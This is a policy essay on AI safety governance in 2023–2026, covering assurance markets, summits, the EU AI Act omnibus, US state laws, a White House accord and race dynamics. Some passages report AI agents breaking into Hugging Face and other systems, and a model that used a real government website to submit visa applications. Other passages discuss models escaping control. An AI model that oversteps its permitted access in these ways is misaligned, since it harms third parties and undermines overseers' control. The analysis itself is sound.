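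The current figure shows that companies will pay for checks, but it doesn't break that spending down by the danger being checked for. The total includes bias audits of hiring software and routine advice on managing AI. The forecast depends on government policy, and the department that made it was also promoting the industry.

Companies usually pay the assurance firms that assess them, which can create a conflict of interest. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German firm it paid, certified its quality system. TÜV said PIP had deceived it, but French courts found TÜV negligent. The EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of private certifier for some products.

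Even an honest assurance market leaves out an important group of risks: harms to people other than the buyer. The hospital in the earlier example pays for a test because it suffers when the software is wrong. If the same software could also help a stranger make a pathogen, it would still read X-rays just as well, and the hospital would gain little by paying more for a version that refused to help.

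### From Bletchley to Delhi

International summits show how governments' emphasis moved from danger towards opportunity.

| Summit | Main declaration | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the EU |
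| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration favouring secure and trustworthy AI, based on voluntary initiatives | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

The most specific safety promises came from the Seoul summit, where 16 companies agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The main news from the Paris summit was investment. At the Delhi summit, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills and economic development.

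The G7, a group of rich democracies, moved the same way. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the group's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked companies in a voluntary code of conduct to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2025 its main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

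Kraus shows that France changed its position on AI regulation before President Trump was elected, so the change cannot be blamed on his administration's opposition to foreign regulation and distrust of the word "safety". In 2022 France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In June 2023 the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and by the end of the year France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company. France became less interested in regulation once it had a domestic company to protect, much as German carmakers' support for environmental rules faded when Chinese firms took the lead.

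The words governments use are only weak evidence of what they do. Britain's AI institute dropped "safety" from its name but expanded its work on loss of control. One reason Britain gave for refusing to sign the Paris text was that it did too little on national security, which suggests Britain was still concerned about risk. Many of the countries at Delhi also had good reason to worry more about getting access to AI than about frontier models they would never build. The clearer loss is that neither Paris nor Delhi produced a safety promise as specific as the companies' pledge in Seoul.

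### The AI Act and European competitiveness

The EU's AI Act is a better test because it is law and has deadlines. Its aims include both promoting the use of trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It entered into force in August 2024, and the next month Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness that criticized the burden of EU technology rules. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act.

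The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI, followed on 19 November. An omnibus is a law that amends several others. Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and insisted on fixed dates so that companies could plan. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

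The omnibus treated two of the Act's main duties very differently:

| | Technical documentation for high-risk systems (Article 11) | Safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Prepare a file that lets authorities check how the system works and whether it meets the rules | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
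| Original start | August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2027 for AI in regulated products | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Change under the omnibus | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products; simpler paperwork for more companies | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Not yet binding | Binding and enforceable |

Under the original Act, a company with 600 employees selling software that ranks job applicants would have needed to document the software's training data, testing, accuracy and human supervision by 2 August 2026. A rejected applicant could then have complained to an authority with the means to investigate. The company now has until 2 December 2027 and may use a simplified form that the original Act offered only to smaller firms.

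The delay will also have effects after 2027. The Act has always exempted most systems already on sale when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. Moving the start date therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of products. The omnibus also clarifies that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A company could launch its hiring software in November 2027 and sell it for years without the file. Software changes often, so many firms will eventually lose the exemption, but they also have a new reason to argue that their updates are minor.

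Besides competitiveness, another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, so under the original date companies would have had to follow rules before anyone had settled what they meant in practice. National governments were late too. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

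Supporters of deregulation were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". But some changes do reduce the duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, though the Commission must write comparable requirements into the law on machines.

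The law also became stricter in some ways. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban includes systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such images. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, can now inspect companies that build applications on their own models.

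### Why the rules for frontier models survived

The duties on frontier models cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to take a model off the market. Few governments have a comparable power designed for AI.

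These rules probably survived because they cost European industry little. Only a handful of companies build such models, and most are American, whereas the high-risk rules fall on thousands of European manufacturers and employers. Another difference was that frontier developers could follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice in the absence of standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

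Enforcement has started gently. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with the riskiest models. The office has limited means. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts its staff at 145, including 38 in the AI safety team. Britain's institute has far more technical staff than that team but cannot issue fines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

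Concern about growth could still weaken these rules without any change to their text. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to fine an American AI company if it fears tariffs on cars, and the public would see only a long investigation.

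| Check | High-risk systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Somewhat narrower, with machinery moved to another law | Unchanged, including loss of control |
| Strength | Weaker until at least December 2027 | Stronger since August 2026 |
| Priority | Lower costs for companies took priority over the original dates | No known case in which the Commission had to choose |
| Independence | National authorities, many of them set up late | An office inside the Commission, which also handles trade and competitiveness |
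| Openness | Less information in the public register about some systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Public summaries of training data, but much of the safety evidence goes only to the AI Office |

Europe's AI rules therefore lost only part of their substance. The competitiveness agenda weakened the rules that protect job applicants and patients, at least for now, but left the rules on catastrophic risk unchanged. Someone who mainly fears loss of control could call that a good result, but it took away more than a year of protection against unfair automated decisions.

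### Safety research that improves the product

Companies' choice of research follows the same pattern. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what a system should do. Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. The method made models better at following instructions, and it was also extremely valuable commercially because it made ChatGPT possible.

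Once safety and product quality overlap, a company can report progress on safety after doing little except building a better model. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and checked whether safety tests allow it. They combined each model's results on many tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then measured how closely results on safety tests rose with that score across dozens of models. For two popular tests, one of truthful answers and one of moral judgment, the correlation was about 80%. Results on some tests of bias did not improve in this way. On questions about dangerous weapons knowledge, more capable models were less safe because they knew more.

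A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models tell users fewer falsehoods, users benefit. But companies will pursue that improvement anyway, so public money and campaigners' effort can do more elsewhere.

Later studies found more cases where greater capability did not make models safer. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues separated accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are true, from honesty, meaning whether it states what it believes when it has a reason to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The same year Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions that have no answer. The exact scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The Hugging Face break-in is more recent evidence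 that a model's capability can itself make it dangerous.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on deliberately building misaligned models to study them, on the risks of many AI systems interacting, or on designs that would be safe from the start, and judged that companies were unlikely to gain much stronger incentives to work on these subjects. The companies published a good deal on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although it brought in little revenue at the time. Some of their researchers and managers care about the risks, and a reputation for safety helps with recruitment.

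Such commitments are vulnerable when a product needs the same resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Such research needs other funders, such as charities or the British institute, but their grants are tiny compared with the companies' own research budgets.

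### Who decides what counts as safe?

When safety helps sell products, companies have an incentive to define it to their own advantage. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied 75 public documents on safety from three major AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for a failure. The companies described risk as urgent and wide-ranging, and proposed continuous monitoring and gradual release as the remedy. If safety is defined this way, releasing a product is part of making it safe, and a decision not to release it is hard to justify.

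De and colleagues interpreted what companies wrote, so they cannot show how the companies behaved. There is also a good argument for gradual release, since some faults appear only when millions of people use a product. That argument is weaker for a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. For example, a model could satisfy a law against mass-casualty disasters and still discriminate against job applicants, or the reverse. This vagueness helps advocates build a coalition with companies and business ministries, but it also lets those partners deliver the cheapest version of safety and claim to have done what they agreed to.

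The least demanding version of AI safety is probably paperwork. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, warned that the term would reduce broad political demands, such as limits on surveillance and more power for workers, to audits and risk management. The growth of the assurance market fits that warning. But the omnibus delayed the paperwork too, so some governments found even these modest demands too burdensome.

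### Which demands pay for themselves?

Several of the six demands that advocates make can also benefit companies commercially. Protecting model weights from theft also protects a trade secret. Research on control is more profitable when it produces agents that do what customers ask than when it is aimed at detecting rare sabotage that no customer has seen. Safeguards against misuse protect a company from lawsuits, but they drive customers away when they block harmless requests.

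The power to halt a model costs little until someone uses it, and testing costs little until it delays a launch. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, a test that it passes may cost a few million dollars and reassure buyers, but a failed test that delays the launch by three months costs $2.5 billion, and more if a competitor launches first. A ministry responsible for growth will therefore readily pay for testing but resist long delays. The American order of June 2026 is consistent with this pattern, as its final text gave officials less time with a model than an earlier draft did. Slower development has no commercial benefit for the leading companies, and international limits have one only if competitors accept them too.

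Governments can give companies a financial reason to prevent harm by making them compensate everyone their models harm, including people who aren't their customers. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims of AI to claim compensation, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of the same turn towards competitiveness that led to the omnibus.

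## Does the need for public consent give AI safety a firmer hold?

A rule that delays a profitable AI model may reduce a country's growth without improving its defence. An elected government may still adopt the rule if enough voters want it. Legitimation, the state's need to keep its citizens' consent, can therefore give a government reason to meet demands that finance ministries and security agencies would resist, such as slower development or limits on surveillance.

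But a government can sometimes win consent without reducing the danger. If voters fear that companies will lose control of AI, an announcement may well calm them, because they can't see whether the risk has changed. An announcement wouldn't be enough if hackers emptied the country's banks, because people would see that their money was still missing.

### Laws that reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman described this process in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Most people who fear a powerful industry are unorganized and cannot follow the details of its regulation. When a legislature passes a law with broad promises, the publicity persuades them that the problem is being handled, and they stop watching. Each clause affects the companies' profits, so they continue to monitor the law and bargain with officials over how to apply it. The public gets reassurance, while the companies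 get most of the material benefits. Edelman's examples included American antitrust law and the regulation of railways and utilities.

A vague law can have practical effects if it includes a specific duty that outsiders can enforce in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, was largely a declaration of principles, but it also required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. A court rebuked the Atomic Energy Commission under this act in 1971. The useful questions about an AI measure are therefore who has to do something burdensome and who can make them do it.

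### What voters want, and how much

In polls, large majorities of Americans favour AI regulation. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The wording slightly favoured the cautious option because it included data security, which is popular for its own reasons, and didn't mention any loss of jobs or income.

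Americans' general feelings about AI are also negative. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026 found that 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones. AI's net rating was lower than that of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

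Britain is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* puts the figure in the previous survey at 62%.

People can easily agree with a statement in a poll, but politicians care more about which issues decide votes. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (Leicht, 2025) argued that AI safety disappeared when people had to rank their priorities, whereas its opponents could appeal to the economy and American supremacy. Even among worries about AI, extinction ranked last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, behind issues such as jobs and surveillance.

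AI had become a more prominent issue by the November 2026 elections. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes a congressional press release, according to which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. But voters can consider AI a major issue and still base their vote on something else, such as food prices. The members of Congress who issued the release also had a reason to choose striking numbers.

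### What the states require

California and New York have passed the main American laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Both laws are weaker than the bills their supporters first proposed.

| | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025 |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut models down, pay for outside audits | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
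| Power to forbid a dangerous release | Yes | No | No, although the version legislators passed in June 2025 included one |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that caused harm | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
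| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

A company whose model brings in $10 billion a year earns $1 million in less than an hour, so the fines alone will not deter it. The duty to follow a published plan matters more, because it lets a state attorney general enforce what was a voluntary promise. But the company writes the plan itself and can change it later if it publishes its reasons. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, a warning that applies at least as well to the milder law he signed a year later.

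SB 53 also has a gap that the events of 2026 exposed. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody could fall outside both.

The state laws have at least survived several attempts at federal override. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits popular opposition, which the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled, and says it worked because senators believed it was genuine. Many Republican governors also wanted to keep their own powers, and Blackburn wanted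 to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations, so fear of catastrophe was at most a small part of the coalition's motivation.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress was still deadlocked the following September.

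### The break-ins reach the White House

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. These incidents gave the public concrete examples of loss of control. The Hugging Face hack also led to a class action in California, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs rely on a state computer crime law and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

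On 29 September, five weeks before the congressional elections, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies. The meeting aimed to address Americans' fears about the technology, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to:

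- set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- hire an independent external auditor to check those controls;
- have a committee of the board review the results.

The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, but on the same day Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth.

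In July 2023, President Biden's administration had already obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, under a president from the other party, voluntary auditing was again the main federal response, this time with deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and that the companies have until the end of the month to hire their auditors. If a company misses that deadline, the public will know that it broke a promise, but the accord provides no penalty.

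### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, but the first purpose he gave it was keeping America in the lead.

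The firmest obligation is on the task force itself, which has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). That period began with the first formal meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report is due in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but it did commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability".

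The task force also warned companies after Anthropic disclosed an incident involving one of its models. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The task force said that developers must report such incidents immediately and that slow notification "will not be tolerated", but it did not specify a penalty.

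The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out the definitions, which are broader than California's. A control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets past the measures meant to limit it, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Events in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving do not count. The guidance also covers near-misses and recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate the causes before restarting a system. The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident under this definition but not as a reportable incident under SB 53. The federal definition is more useful, but companies are only required to follow California's.

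At a White House meeting on November 12, the task force recommended that agencies limit penalties over cybersecurity incidents for at least a year to encourage companies to report them, according to an unnamed official in JRJ's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies that failed to report, and shortly before that the FTC had hinted at legal action over unsafe products.

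Leniency can be good safety policy. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is also useful to a prosecutor. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots avoid most penalties if they promptly report their own accidental mistakes. Pilots send these reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. But Michael, who is designing the reporting system for AI companies, also wrote the Pentagon's case for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to send him an honest account of its failures.

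### The safety caucus

On 19 November, 26 members of the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven are Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The founders cited the break-ins and named loss of control as one of their concerns. They plan to promote bills from both parties and to bring in experts and developers after an incident.

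A caucus is an informal group, so it cannot pass a law or make a company testify, and this one includes 6% of House members. Its members' support will matter when they have to vote for a bill that the White House or a large employer opposes.

### The five checks

| Check | California and New York | Accord and Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control, with a narrow definition of incidents in California | Weapons, cyberattacks and unintended behaviour by models, alongside American leadership in AI |
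| Strength | Binding but cheap to obey | Voluntary, with deadlines but no stated penalties |
| Priority | Neither state kept the power to forbid a dangerous release | The president promised not to restrict development |
| Independence | State attorneys general do not answer to the White House | Leaders report to the president, and companies hire their own auditors |
| Openness | Public safety plans, but mostly confidential incident reports | A public accord, with audit results going to company boards |

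Public pressure has broadened federal policy more than it has strengthened it. The president's order of June 2026 dealt almost entirely with how models could help hackers. By October, federal officials were also studying models that act without instructions. Public pressure was only part of the reason, because the break-ins had alarmed security officials as well as voters.

The state laws are the most independent. They survived a hostile administration because governors and state legislators answer to different voters and wanted to keep their powers. If the president loses interest in the accord, nobody outside the companies has the authority to keep it going.

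### The dispute over a mass movement

Some advocates think stronger AI safety measures will come only with organized public support. In September 2025, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against building a public movement for AI safety because useful policy has to change with the technology. A movement that had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Its members would also have had no equivalent of road deaths by which to judge their progress. Leicht expected easier causes, such as jobs, data centres and hostility to technology companies, to take over until the founders no longer controlled what the movement asked for.

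Leicht also thought a movement could damage existing support. Senators took the opposition to the ban on state laws seriously because it looked spontaneous. If donors to AI safety groups had paid to organize it, opponents could have dismissed it as manufactured. Expert organizations would also have to answer for protesters' worst behaviour. Leicht preferred narrow groups with their own constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that had worked on laws against sexual images of children.

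Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports the opposing case from several organizers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that persuasion alone can never match the industry's money, so AI safety needs allies who bring votes. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a pro-industry political fund, had reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy also says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will shape the result. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Organizers who want larger crowds would talk about jobs, children and surveillance first and connect these to loss of control later.

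Both sides cite the environmental movement, which in Germany gained much of its influence while it was still outside the state. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that climate campaigners can disagree about tactics because they share one overall goal. AI's critics don't have such a goal yet, since striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence want different things. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US favours a broad movement but accepts part of Leicht's warning, since climate change became a partisan issue in America as the climate movement grew.

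Events since then support parts of each case. At the September meeting, the executives agreed to reduce opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or helping to lower energy costs. This is close to the takeover Leicht feared, because a government can satisfy people angry about a data centre without making the models inside it any safer. Leicht also worried about guilt by association. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Seven months later Republicans were still willing to join a group with "AI Safety" in its name, so the damage appears to have been limited.

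Leicht had also doubted that ordinary accidents would build support for AI safety, because AI might go well until it went catastrophically wrong. But the break-ins gave the country a warning it could survive, and they moved the White House further in three months than protest had in three years. That is some evidence for Jack Goldstone's view that timing matters more than organization.

The November elections are weaker evidence. The 43% share of voters who trusted neither party suggests that AI had not yet become a partisan issue, which would help anyone trying to build a broad coalition. But the elections do not show that a movement could grow without dividing the parties, because no large AI safety movement took part in the campaign. They also could not show whether the public would reward a politician who made voters accept a delayed product or a lost job, because the accord, the task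 force and the caucus required no such sacrifice.

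## Can national security framing address a danger all countries share?

Voters can press their government to restrain the AI companies it regulates, but they have no such influence over laboratories abroad. If a model escapes its developer's control and copies itself across the internet, every country faces the danger, whichever country built the model. But governments usually measure the success of national security policy against rivals. A government may think it is getting safer because its lead is growing, even as the danger it shares with its rival also grows.

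A calculation with invented numbers shows when this matters. Two countries are each developing a powerful model, and each can take care or rush. The chance that somebody loses control is 2% if both take care, 6% if one rushes and 10% if both rush. If somebody does, each country loses 100 points. If nobody does, a country that rushes alone finishes first, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one country's expected loss, depending on how many points its government thinks it would lose if the rival finished first.

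| What the countries do | Rival's victory costs 20 | Rival's victory costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| Only this country rushes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Only the rival rushes | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| Both rush | 19.0 | 12.3 |

If a government loses 20 points when its rival wins the race, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both governments then rush, and each expects to lose 19 points, compared with 11.8 if both took care. If a government loses only 5 points when its rival wins, taking care is better whatever the rival does, although the technology is just as dangerous. Advocates who persuade a government that losing the race would be a disaster may therefore make it less careful, while persuading it that rushing is more dangerous than it thought could have the opposite effect.

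### Fear of a rival and fear of the technology

American institutions have expressed both fears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

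The government texts used two different logics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as risk management, and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, as a response to a threat. In the order, regulation accounted for 20.3% of the codings and militarization for 1.6%. In the report, regulation accounted for 3.3% and militarization for 10.7%. The report also mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as ordinary policy.

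The combinations of codes are more revealing than the totals. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times but with "regulation" only once. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". These pairings suggest the writers associated enemies with military strength and catastrophes with control of the technology.

Most of the technical organizations spoke of protecting humanity rather than the United States. Examples include three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. The Dialogues bring together Chinese and Western scientists, so their global language is unsurprising.

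Twenty-five selected texts cannot show how common each logic is in American policy, and a long commission report adds far more to the raw counts than a one-sentence statement. Threat language came mostly from President Trump's first term and risk language from Biden's presidency, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this pattern inconclusive because they found too few such references for a full comparison. The study still shows that different parts of the same government could describe AI in very different ways.

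Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also explain how a policy that a government adopts out of self-interest can protect other countries. A government that fears a biological attack might require AI developers to limit what their models reveal about pathogens, which would make such attacks less likely everywhere. Likewise, if the US government makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also keeps the weights from criminals. They point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for their own security before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme.

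In their view, the outcome depends on whether governments worry more about AI itself or about a rival's use of it. National measures against AI's dangers can make cooperation easier, but a race to defeat a rival can make states less careful and, at the extreme, tempt one to attack the other's data centres.

### Three strategies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI systems would be able to do AI research by about 2027. He argued that such systems could quickly produce superintelligence, which might give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. He expected the US government to take charge of development in a national project, because start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies.

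Safety was part of Aschenbrenner's case for speed. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making its systems safe, while a lead of only one or two months would force it to keep racing through the most dangerous period. Once its victory looked certain, he thought, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note, Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm, so his forecast coincided with a business interest.

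Nathan Sears's theory of macrosecuritization concerns attempts to make humanity the thing to be protected. Critics soon used it to argue that Aschenbrenner's story would help create the race it described. If American officials declare that the country must win, Chinese officials have good reason to speed up, and their response then seems to prove the Americans right. A project that could defeat nuclear deterrence would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. The critics doubted that Washington would ever use its lead to improve safety. During the Cold War, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. The critics wanted governments to consider a moratorium or a joint international project, options that Aschenbrenner had dismissed with little argument.

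In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a third approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They thought a state would try to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate it or escape control. The state could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, launch cyberattacks on its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither gains much from racing to build superintelligence. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

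The proposal turns a shared danger into a national interest, because a state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI has a selfish reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make the threat of sabotage more stable by agreeing which attacks would come first, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. They also wanted to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces. That last aim is hard to reconcile with deterrence, since China may see the strength that reassures the United States as preparation for a sudden push for AI dominance.

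### Detection, trust and lead time

All three strategies depend on knowing what the other side is doing. Aschenbrenner's project would need to know how large its lead was before using any of it. An international moratorium would need a way to catch countries that cheat, and deterrence works only if a state notices a dangerous project before it succeeds.

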